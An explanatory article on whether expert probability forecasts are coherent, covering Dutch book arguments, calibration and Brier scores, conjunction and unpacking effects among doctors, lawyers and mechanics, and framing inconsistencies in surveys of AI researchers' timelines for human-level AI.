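# How coherent expert forecasts are, and how far expert judgement reaches on new technologies

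## What does it mean for an expert's forecasts to be coherent?

Governments, companies and researchers often ask experts how likely a new technology is and when it might arrive. The answers are usually probabilities, such as a 30% chance of a commercial fusion power plant by 2045, or a 10% chance that anyone will emulate a human brain (run a computer model detailed enough to reproduce what the brain does) this century. Psychologists, statisticians and philosophers judge such answers by two standards, coherence and accuracy. A person's forecasts are coherent if their probabilities are consistent with each other under the rules of probability, regardless of what happens, and accurate if they match what happens.

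The accuracy of forecasts about a technology that nobody has built is hard to check, because the outcome may be decades away. Researchers can test coherence without waiting for the outcome. The test in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses only the stated probabilities and the known logical relations between the events, so a researcher can run it on the day the answers come in. Coherence is therefore the natural thing to examine first in forecasts about brain emulation or human-level AI.

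### Who counts as an expert

The word "expert" covers people with rather different skills. A subject specialist studies the field in question, like a neuroscientist who estimates the odds of brain emulation. A practitioner makes relevant judgements as part of a job and learns how they turned out; the weather forecaster is the usual example. A trained forecaster may not know any field in depth but has practised making numerical forecasts of uncertain events and has a track record. The best known of these are the superforecasters, generalists whose past forecasts ranked among the most accurate in a tournament or on a forecasting platform. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, define them as the top 2% of forecasters in one large geopolitical tournament.

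One person can be more than one of these. But people often cite evidence about one group in support of another, and it may not carry over. Weather forecasters learn within hours whether it rained. Their record gives little reason to trust a physicist's date for fusion power, since the physicist has probably never seen a forecast of that kind reach its date.

### The rules

The axioms of probability are short. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, every probability lies between 0 and 1, a claim that must be true has probability 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Add the definition of a conditional probability (the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened) and four working rules follow:

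- An event and its negation sum to 1. An engineer who gives 30% to a commercial fusion plant by 2045 must give 70% to there being none.
- A conjunction is no likelier than either of its parts. "Chemists build a molecular assembler and a company sells its products" cannot beat "chemists build a molecular assembler".
- A later deadline is no less likely than an earlier one. Whoever gives 20% to human-level AI by 2035 must give at least 20% to human-level AI by 2045.
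- P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). If a full scan of a human brain by 2060 has a 50% chance, and a working emulation by that date has a 40% chance given the scan, then both together have a 20% chance.

Under the deadline rule, a first arrival by 2045 must get at least as high a probability as a first arrival by 2035. A first arrival by 2045 happens either by 2035 or between 2035 and 2045. It can't happen in both periods, so its probability is the sum of the probabilities for the two, and the second can't be negative. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an election example with the same structure. A candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote has also won by at least 1%, so the wider event must get at least as high a probability. The paper also uses the rule that probabilities must sum to 1 across a partition, which is a list of outcomes of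 which exactly one must occur.

The multiplication rule matters most for new technology. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, point out that developing a new product typically requires a series of events to go right, so the overall chance can be low even when every step is likely. They report an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel with this structure. Most subjects preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with each marble put back, rather than on drawing one once from a bag that was half red. The first bet has a probability of 0.9^7, or about 0.48, and the second has a probability of 0.50.

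### Why obey them?

The standard answer, which goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability" and Bruno de Finetti's work of 1937, treats a probability as a price. Suppose an engineer gives a 60% chance that there will be a commercial fusion plant by 2045 and, asked separately, a 60% chance that there won't. For the engineer, $6 is then a fair price for a ticket that pays $10 if the plant exists, and also for a ticket that pays $10 if it doesn't. A bettor sells the engineer both tickets for $12. Exactly one pays out, so the engineer loses $2 whatever happens. If the engineer had given each outcome 40%, the bettor would buy both tickets from the engineer for $8 and collect $10, again making $2.

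A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. The Dutch book theorem holds that any prices that break the axioms of probability allow a Dutch book. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the axioms. The modern use of "coherent" for beliefs that are safe in this way comes from de Finetti.

Incoherence also comes in degrees, which Andrews and Sarkar measure by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar of total stake. The engineer's two tickets have a combined stake of $20 and lose $2, so their incoherence is 0.10. Each of the two 60% figures would also have to move by 10 percentage points to reach the nearest coherent pair, 50% and 50%. Their data are language models' forecasts of stock returns. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of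 return and 0.8167 to the combined range, although the parts add up to 0.7833. A bettor who buys the parts and sells the whole, staking a third of a dollar on each of the three bets, is sure to gain about 1.1 cents.

The main objection is that nobody has to bet. The engineer can turn the tickets down, or may never meet a bettor shrewd enough to offer them. The argument is weakened further because a bettor who took the opposite sides would guarantee the engineer a profit, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech Book". If the problem with incoherence were lost money, the engineer could avoid it by refusing to bet, which is not irrational.

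Defenders reply that the money only illustrates a fault that was already there. Ramsey argued that a person who breaks the laws of probability would choose differently depending on the form in which the options were presented. The first ticket is worth $6 given the engineer's 60% for the plant, but $4 given the 60% against it. Refusing to bet doesn't remove this inconsistency. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, starts without bets. It is a failure of logic to believe P while disbelieving "P or Q", and he asks whether it is not much the same failure to believe P more strongly than "P or Q". A forecaster who thinks human-level AI is more likely by 2035 than by 2045 has done this, with "by 2035" as P and "between 2035 and 2045" as Q.

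The reply works, within limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that incoherence is a defect in how a person evaluates options, given some idealised assumptions about how belief connects with preference, but doubts that every incoherent person is irrational. Someone who has not seen the proof of a theorem can reasonably be less than certain of it, even though the usual reading of the probability axioms requires certainty about logical truths. That exception hardly excuses a forecaster who gives an earlier deadline a higher probability than a later one. Yuan and colleagues also raise a simpler problem for anyone who has to act on the forecasts, which is that nobody can tell what to do with estimates that directly conflict. Whatever the right probability of the fusion plant is, at least one of the engineer's two numbers is off by ten percentage points or more.

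### Coherent and wrong

A coherent forecaster can still be a bad one. Andrews and Sarkar imagine someone who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%, which is a coherent forecast. A futurist who is certain that the first molecular factory will open on 1 January 2031 is also coherent, as long as they give every other date a probability of zero. A forecaster who gives 71% to an event and 30% to its negation is incoherent but may still be very accurate, although de Finetti proved that some coherent pair of probabilities would score better whether or not the event happened.

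Accuracy has to be measured separately from coherence, and one measure is calibration. An expert is well calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. Likewise, if an expert gives many ranges that should each have a 98% chance of containing the true value, about 98% of them should contain it. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, the true value fell outside such ranges about 30% of the time, instead of 2%. People seldom notice their own miscalibration because they would have to tally all the events to which they gave the same probability, and hardly anyone groups events that way.

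Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes wet days from dry ones. The usual remedy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950. In the form that Yuan and colleagues use, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25.

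Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not play. Suppose a forecaster really believes the probability is p but reports q. The score he should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q equals p. Exaggerating costs him, and so does hedging.

Brier illustrated his score with ten real forecasts of rain. They scored 0.19 on his original scale, which adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2, or 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecast of 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but it would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, more than twice as bad. Practitioners were not always well calibrated. When Brier sorted a longer series of 85 forecasts into bands by stated probability, it rained no more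 than half the time in any band, even the one from 80% to 100%.

Both measures need a good number of forecasts whose outcomes are known. A single miss at 90% doesn't prove bad calibration, since one in ten such forecasts should be wrong even if the forecaster is well calibrated.

### Three findings that are easy to confuse

Reports that "experts are inconsistent" can refer to any of three things.

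One kind of incoherence is a person contradicting himself. To detect it, a researcher has to ask the same person related questions. Collins and colleagues reanalyse an experiment in which 58 psychology students judged sets of four statements on 60 topics. In one set, the students gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other of them was. A student's figures for Armstrong and Aldrin should add up to the figure for "one or the other", and any gap is an inconsistency in that student's own judgements. Some students saw the four statements one after another, while the rest saw them spread out among the other topics, where a contradiction is harder to spot.

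Another is a framing effect, a difference between two random groups who answer the same question in two forms. No individual in either group need be incoherent. Tversky and Kahneman had one group state, for 24 quantities such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, a value that the truth had only a 10% chance of exceeding, or only a 10% chance of falling below. A second group saw the median answers and gave the odds directly. The two tasks are formally equivalent, so the second group should have given odds of 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1. Neither group was well calibrated: events that the first group had put at 10% occurred 24% of the time, while events that the second group put at 34% on average occurred 26% of the time. Surveys of AI researchers have also found framing effects. Because people are assigned to the two forms at random, such a difference must come from the form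 of the question or from chance. It doesn't show whether any one person, shown both forms side by side, would stand by both answers.

The last is a set of group medians that are inconsistent with one another, which can happen even when each member's forecasts are coherent. Suppose exactly one of three reactor designs will be the first to supply commercial fusion power, and three experts each favour a different one.

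| | Design X | Design Y | Design Z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Expert 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Expert 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Median | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.0 |

Each row of opinions is coherent, but the medians add up to only 30%, because taking the median for each question separately does not preserve the total. *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) draws on an older theorem that explains why. Suppose the group's probability for each claim depends only on the members' probabilities for that claim, and is zero whenever every member's probability is zero. Then, if the group is judging more than a single claim and its negation, only a weighted average of the members' probabilities is guaranteed to be coherent. A median taken question by question meets both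 conditions but is not a weighted average, so it must give incoherent results for some groups.

Forecasts with different deadlines are an exception. If every expert gives an event at least as high a probability by 2045 as by 2035, the median for 2045 cannot be lower than the median for 2035. So if the same people answered both questions and the median is lower for the later deadline, at least one of them was incoherent. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, a 2013 paper in decision analysis, bases a method of combining experts' forecasts on medians of such cumulative probabilities.

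Averaging can make a group's forecast incoherent even when each expert is coherent. Predd and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, note that simple averaging works only if every expert is coherent and answers every question. Suppose an optimist gives a technology a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 and 70% by 2045, while a pessimist gives it 10% and 20%. If the optimist answers only the question about 2035 and the pessimist only the one about 2045, the group's forecast drops from 60% by 2035 to 20% by 2045.

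## How coherent are experts on questions within their own field?

Doctors, professional forecasters, mechanics and lawyers have given inconsistent probabilities for events in their own line of work. In most cases, they either judged an event more likely when extra detail made it a better story or gave too little weight to possibilities that the question didn't mention.

### Detail that raises a probability

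Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested 103 internists (specialists in internal medicine). In one problem, a 55-year-old woman had a blood clot in the lung ten days after her gallbladder was removed. The doctors ranked six items by how likely she was to experience them. One item was partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such patients. Another was partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. Every patient with both symptoms has the paralysis, so the pair can't be more likely than the paralysis alone. But across five problems of this kind, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the pair higher, and the figure was at least 73% in every problem.

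Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. Each doctor ranked both items in a single list, so those who made the error contradicted themselves. The doctors seem to have judged probability by how well the symptoms fitted the typical patient, and shortness of breath makes the paralysed patient look more typical. When 32 other physicians ranked the same symptoms by how representative they were of the condition, their average rankings almost matched the rankings by probability, with a correlation above 0.95 in every problem.

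Tversky and Kahneman asked 62 of the doctors how they had understood the items, to check whether they had read "partial paralysis" as "partial paralysis and nothing else", which would have made the ranking defensible. Sixty replied that the symptom was one among those the patient had. Another 24 physicians, mostly hospital residents, answered the same questionnaire and discussed their errors as a group. They didn't defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. The researchers chose the symptoms to provoke this mistake, so the 91% is not an estimate of how often doctors make it at work.

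They also tested forecasters in July 1982, at the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group gave the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other gave the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The first group's average was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47% (geometric means, which limit the pull of a few very high answers). The second event covers only some of the ways the first could happen, but the second group gave it a probability more than three times as high. The difference was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which averaged 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

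This evidence is weaker than the evidence on doctors, because no forecaster saw both versions. Forecasters also answered on a nine-step scale on which 0.1% and 0.5% were adjacent, so the threefold gap amounts to roughly one step. But Tversky and Kahneman think tests on separate groups may give the more realistic picture of everyday reasoning, because people outside a laboratory usually see only one version of a question. A committee that reads a detailed story about how brain emulation will arrive, for example, has no shorter version to compare it with.

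They explain the forecasters' answers by pointing out that an invasion would give a cause for the diplomatic break. Forecasters can easily judge how likely a break would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland, and that probability is high. This raises their estimate of the invasion and the break happening together, although the invasion itself was unlikely.

### Could it be a misunderstanding?

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that many of these "errors" are sensible answers to a different question. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and a fuller story may be more believable. They focused mainly on the Linda problem, also from the 1983 paper. Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement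 than that she was a bank teller. A reader who sees the two options together might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist.

Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule this out. They changed the second option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. They also ran an experiment that didn't use the word "probability", and no reading of "probable" or "and" explains its result. Students chose a sequence of colours to bet on, and won $25 if it came up on successive rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, so it could never win unless the shorter one also appeared. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because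 the extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die.

Wording still affects how many people make the error. When students chose which statement about Linda to bet on, 56% made it, compared with 85% when the question was about probability. Misunderstanding or inattention to the logic probably explains part of the effect in Linda's case, but it can't explain the errors in the die problem, and the doctors' replies to the follow-up question make it a poor explanation of their errors.

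Gigerenzer also argues that people reason better about counts than about the probability of a single event. Some of the best evidence for this is again in the 1983 paper. Students without statistical training estimated what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't exceed the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. When the question asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this error. When it also asked how many were over 55, the error rate dropped to 11%.

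Asking for counts doesn't always remove the error. In 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman ran a set of experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and found conjunction errors in some frequency versions but not in others. In 2021 Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues published a replication with 1,032 participants. The error still appeared for Linda in the frequency format, and making the word "and" less ambiguous did not remove it, but it did not appear for a second character, James. Neither study tested professionals. It is also unclear how a specialist would apply the format to an event that can happen only once, such as the first brain emulation, because the specialist would have to imagine a hundred possible futures rather than count men in a survey.

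### Possibilities that nobody mentions

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that won't start, with seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants divided 100 imagined cases among the branches. Some saw the full tree, while others saw a version without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. People with the shorter tree should have moved the cases from the missing branches into "all other problems".

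Both students and experienced garage mechanics moved far too few cases to "all other problems". Going by the answers to the full tree, students should have put about 47 of the 100 cases there, but they put 14. The mechanics should have put about 44 there and put 22, so they did better than the students but still left out half of what belonged in the category. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches.

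Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the likelihood of causes that a fault tree leaves out. The first is availability, meaning that people don't think of the missing causes. The second is ambiguity. A corroded cable could go under either the battery or the starting system, so someone who can't find one branch may use the other. The third is credibility. A mechanic may assume that whoever drew the tree included all the common faults, so any missing ones must be rare. That inference would be fair if the diagram were honest, and only availability clearly involves bad judgement. But all three lead to the same underestimate if the person who drew the tree forgot a cause, which is likely with a technology that doesn't exist yet.

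### Support theory

In 1994 Amos Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a theory that covers these results. Standard probability theory assigns probabilities to events. Support theory assigns them to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. For each description A, a person has some amount of support s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is A's share of the total support:

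P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If the two descriptions swap places, the formula gives s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)), and the two results add up to 1. The theory therefore predicts that people will usually be coherent about an event and its negation. It predicts incoherence when there are three or more possibilities, because it also assumes that unpacking a description, which means listing the particular ways the event could happen, generally increases its support. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, explain that the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes those they had already thought of more prominent.

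Suppose an engineer is judging whether a fusion plant will open on time or late. She gives "late" a support of 6 and "on time" a support of 4, so she puts the probability of a delay at 6/10, or 0.60. (Only the ratio matters.) Now suppose that a delay has exactly one main cause, either a technical failure, a lack of money or a problem with the licence. When the question lists all three causes, she gives them supports of 4, 3 and 3, which add up to 10 instead of 6. The support for "on time" is still 4, so her probability of a delay rises to 10/14, or about 0.71, although nothing about the plant has changed.

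The discrepancy grows if she judges each cause in a separate question, because the alternative is then a vague "anything else". In the question about technical failure, "anything else" covers a lack of money, a licence problem and a plant that opens on time. Their supports would add up to 10 if they were listed separately, but "anything else" might get a support of only 6.

| Question | Support for the named outcome | Support for "anything else" | Judged probability |
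|---|---|---|---|
| Late because of a technical failure | 4 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Late because of a lack of money | 3 | 7 | 0.30 |
| Late because of the licence | 3 | 7 | 0.30 |
| Sum of the three | | | 1.00 |

The three causes now have a total probability of 1.00, compared with 0.60 for a delay of any kind. If she also keeps 0.40 for opening on time, the probabilities of the four outcomes add up to 1.40, even though exactly one of them will happen.

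Researchers cannot measure support directly, so they infer it from the judgements. The theory's unpacking assumption predicts the direction of the error but not its size. Researchers can still test the direction, and professionals are a good group to test it on.

### Doctors and lawyers

Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford a case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of the doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same choices plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The second group gave 69% in total to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. Most of the extra probability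 came from gastroenteritis, which got 31% from the first group and 16% from the second. It is striking that naming the extra diagnoses made such a difference to doctors, because appendicitis is a well-known cause of pain in that part of the abdomen.

In another experiment, 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University read about a 67-year-old man in hospital after a heart attack. Each judged the probability of one of four outcomes.

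| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this stay in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Sum | 164% |

The probabilities should sum to 100%, but the 95% confidence interval for their sum ran from 134% to 194%. With only two outcomes the excess disappeared, as support theory predicts. When 149 medical students judged the same case, half gave the patient a 78% chance of surviving the stay and the other half gave him a 21% chance of dying during it, for a total of 99%.

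That second result also helps to answer the objection that asking about a particular outcome might suggest to the doctor that it is reasonably likely. If it did, the students should have overestimated both survival and death, but they did not. The Tel Aviv physicians also knew that other physicians were judging other outcomes. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that such suggestions may contribute to the effect, but not that they fully explain it.

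All of these comparisons were between separate groups, but *Probabilistic reasoning and clinical decision-making* (2003) asked each of 84 residents and trained physicians for the probability of every diagnosis on a list for one patient with chest pain. 65% of the doctors gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%, which is incoherent because the diagnoses were supposed to exclude one another. The totals ranged from 44% to 290%, with a mean of 137%. A total of 44% can be coherent if the doctor thinks the patient probably has something not on the list. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami later found incoherent probabilities among intelligence analysts too.

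Fox and Birke (2002), in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, ran six studies of experienced attorneys, using tort, custody and antitrust cases. The attorneys' probabilities for two complementary outcomes added up to about 1, but their probabilities for three or more exclusive outcomes generally added up to more than 1. They judged an outcome more likely when it was broken down into the particular ways it could come about.

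Unpacking can also change decisions. In Fox and Birke's last study, details about how the client might win made rejection of a settlement offer more likely, and details about how the client might lose made acceptance more likely. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students, mentioning either sinusitis alone or sinusitis and four other, more serious conditions. In the first version 20% recommended a CT scan of the head, and in the second 32% did, although all five conditions were possible in both.

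### Imagining the future in detail

Planners often ask experts to imagine several futures in detail, hoping to make them more open-minded. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In one experiment, specialists judged how likely Canada was to hold together or break up, and then worked through detailed scenarios leading to different outcomes. They then gave higher probabilities to the outcomes they had imagined, including mutually exclusive ones, and the totals went above 1. Because the same people gave all the probabilities, disagreement between experts can't explain the incoherence.

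The effect was larger among the experts whom Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas, than among hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, even though the foxes were the more accurate forecasters in the rest of his research. A plausible reason is that foxes could see some merit in every scenario. A hedgehog who finds most of them absurd will not judge them much more probable.

To reduce overconfidence, Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis. Tetlock's results are compatible with that advice, but they show that anyone following it has to describe all the alternatives in similar detail and then make the probabilities add up to 1. A workshop that writes five vivid scenarios for human-level AI and asks in turn how likely each one is does neither. Tversky and Kahneman add that scenarios make a plan's success seem more likely than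 an equally probable failure, because success makes a single story, whereas failure could come about in many unlikely ways.

### What expertise changed

Knowledge of the subject helped people think of possibilities, as it did with the mechanics, but there is little sign that it protected them from the conjunction fallacy. The internists' error rate of 91% is about the same as that of students with no statistical training, 89% and 92% of whom made the error when ranking statements about Linda and another invented character.

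Training in probability helped more, but only in some conditions. Tversky and Kahneman asked 32 doctoral students in decision science at Stanford, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics, to do the same rankings. Between 83% and 85% of them made the error when the two critical statements were in a list of eight. When people instead rated the statements in a simpler format that made their relation obvious, the error rate was 36% among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and 82% among undergraduates who had taken none. The courses seem to have taught people to apply the rule once they noticed it was relevant, without changing which description felt more likely. Kahneman recalled in his Nobel lecture that his first paper with Tversky reported errors of intuition among statistically sophisticated researchers.

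Professional options traders show the same divide. Craig Fox, Brett Rogers and Tversky reported in 1996 that traders priced gambles with known odds at exactly their expected value. When the payoff depended on a stock's future price, the traders had to judge the odds themselves, and their prices no longer fitted a coherent set of probabilities. An expert forecasting a new technology must also judge the odds, and usually answers one question at a time, without a related question alongside it to show that the rule applies.

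## How much do forecasts of advanced AI change with the wording of the question?

AI researchers are usually in that position when they forecast advanced AI. In the largest surveys of their views, each person answers only one of several versions of a question, and the group's forecast depends heavily on the version. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran these surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024 among people who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported its main figures.

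### All tasks and all jobs

The surveys ask about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both concern feasibility rather than adoption.

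An occupation is either one complicated task or several simpler ones, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a coherent forecaster would give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI for any deadline. In all four surveys, however, the pooled forecasts put FAOL decades later than HLMI.

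| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The order is also wrong at lower probabilities. In the 2023 forecasts, the chance of HLMI reached 10% in 2027, and the chance of FAOL reached 10% in 2037.

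Each respondent got one of the two questions at random. In 2023, 1,714 gave usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. The gap is therefore a difference between groups and doesn't show that any one researcher is incoherent. But chance is very unlikely to produce gaps this large in the same direction four times.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the date a third way. They asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for FAOL. This makes the FAOL forecast look like the outlier, although a projection for a typical area should be shorter than a forecast for all tasks, which depends on the slowest area.

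### Why are the dates so far apart?

Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) long before full automation of labor. Respondents may have taken "task" to mean something narrow and well specified, or something purely mental, and thought of a job as also involving physical work and responsibility for vague goals. A researcher who read the questions that way could coherently expect HLMI first. But the definition of HLMI covers every task, and the specific tasks elsewhere in the same survey include folding laundry and installing the wiring in a house. Respondents may also have thought about adoption when they read "full automation of labor", which would explain a long delay, but only if they disregarded the instruction not to consider it.

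Another difference is that only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption. If researchers expected a war or some other disaster to halt research, they could coherently give FAOL a later date. But the disaster would have to be both likely and close. In the 2023 forecast, the probability of HLMI rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, so it is perhaps 30% in 2037, when the probability of FAOL is 10%. If the instruction were the only difference between the questions, then

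P(no disruption) × 0.30 ≤ 0.10,

so the chance of a disruption by 2037 would have to be at least two in three. It is hard to believe that a typical researcher was so pessimistic about the next fourteen years.

The questions asked before FAOL are a better explanation. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated a date for it. Someone who has just said that the hardest job will take 80 years can't consistently say that all jobs will take 30. People who answered the HLMI question had no such prompt and may have overlooked the hardest tasks, much as the mechanics in the fault-tree experiment neglected causes missing from the diagram. In that case, the HLMI dates are earlier than respondents would give after more thought. Respondents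 may also have given too much weight to a single hard-to-automate occupation in their FAOL answers.

AI Impacts could test this by asking a random half of respondents the occupation questions before the HLMI question, and by asking another group for both dates. Until someone does, a headline such as "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" gives the answer to only one of two questions, when the answer to the other is two generations later.

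### Asking for a year or for a probability

The surveys also vary the format of every timing question. Half of the respondents get fixed probabilities, and say in how many years HLMI will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half get fixed years, and give the probability that HLMI will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Questions about the other milestones use 50 years instead of 40, because of a mistake in 2016 that Grace and colleagues kept so the surveys would be comparable.) In both formats, respondents give three points on the same curve, so a coherent forecaster would give the same forecast in either one.

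The question format made a large difference in 2023. One group gave years for fixed probabilities, and its median raw answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. The other group gave probabilities for fixed years, and its median raw answer for the chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%. Grace and colleagues then fitted curves to the answers, which put the 50% date 17 years away for the fixed-probability group and 34 years away for the fixed-year group. The first format alone would have given a date of 2040, and the second 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The fixed-year format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

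Tversky and Kahneman compared the same two formats in an experiment on quantities such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, and the answers also differed. Nobody has established what causes the difference in the AI surveys. Perhaps asking for the year in which HLMI becomes 90% likely suggests that it will certainly come, whereas respondents given a list of years can assign low probabilities to all of them.

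Each person kept the same format throughout the survey, so this too is a framing effect between groups. But the surveys also contain some direct evidence that individuals were incoherent. In 2023, 206 of 2,752 respondents (about 7%) gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the deadline got later, which breaks the deadline rule. In 2022, 38 of 711 (about 5%) did so. Some may have misread the question and divided 100% among the three dates. Grace and colleagues excluded these answers before fitting any curves, so the published forecasts leave out the clearest contradictions.

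### How three numbers become a headline

Analysts calculate the published dates from survey responses, so the dates aren't the answers of a median researcher. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that this calculation has two steps, both of which require judgement. An analyst must fit a continuous curve to each person's three points, then combine the curves. Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions, a flexible family of curves, and averaged the probabilities across respondents.

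The choice of curve matters most when the 50% date lies beyond the dates in the question. Suppose a researcher gives FAOL a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 50. One curve that comes close to these answers is

P(FAOL within t years) = 1 − e^(−0.0105t),

which belongs to the gamma family and reaches 50% after 66 years. Another is

P(FAOL within t years) = 0.6 × (1 − e^(−0.02t)),

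which allows a 40% chance that FAOL never happens, and reaches 50% after 90 years. Both are within about two percentage points of all three answers, so the answers can hardly decide between them. A gamma curve always ends at 100%, which rules out the view that full automation may be impossible. In 2023 the FAOL date was 93 years away, but the fixed-year respondents gave no probabilities for anything beyond 50 years. Their part of that date depends on the shape of the curve.

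The method of combining the curves matters when people disagree widely. Suppose three researchers give 50% dates that are 10, 20 and 200 years away, and their curves are all exponential. The median of their dates is 20 years. The average of their probabilities reaches 50% after about 25 years, while the average of their dates is 77 years. Averaging dates gives a meaningless result if anyone answers "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded in 2023 as 100 million years. One such answer among a thousand respondents would add 100,000 years to the average. The effect on averaged probabilities is modest. If a tenth of respondents say "never", the rest have to reach an average of 56% before the whole group reaches 50%.

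*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answer in its 2016 survey for a 50% chance of full automation of labour (FAOL) as 100 years, but the pooled forecast from the same survey is 120 years, or 2136. Part of the difference probably comes from the question format, since only people given the fixed-probability version could answer with a number of years.

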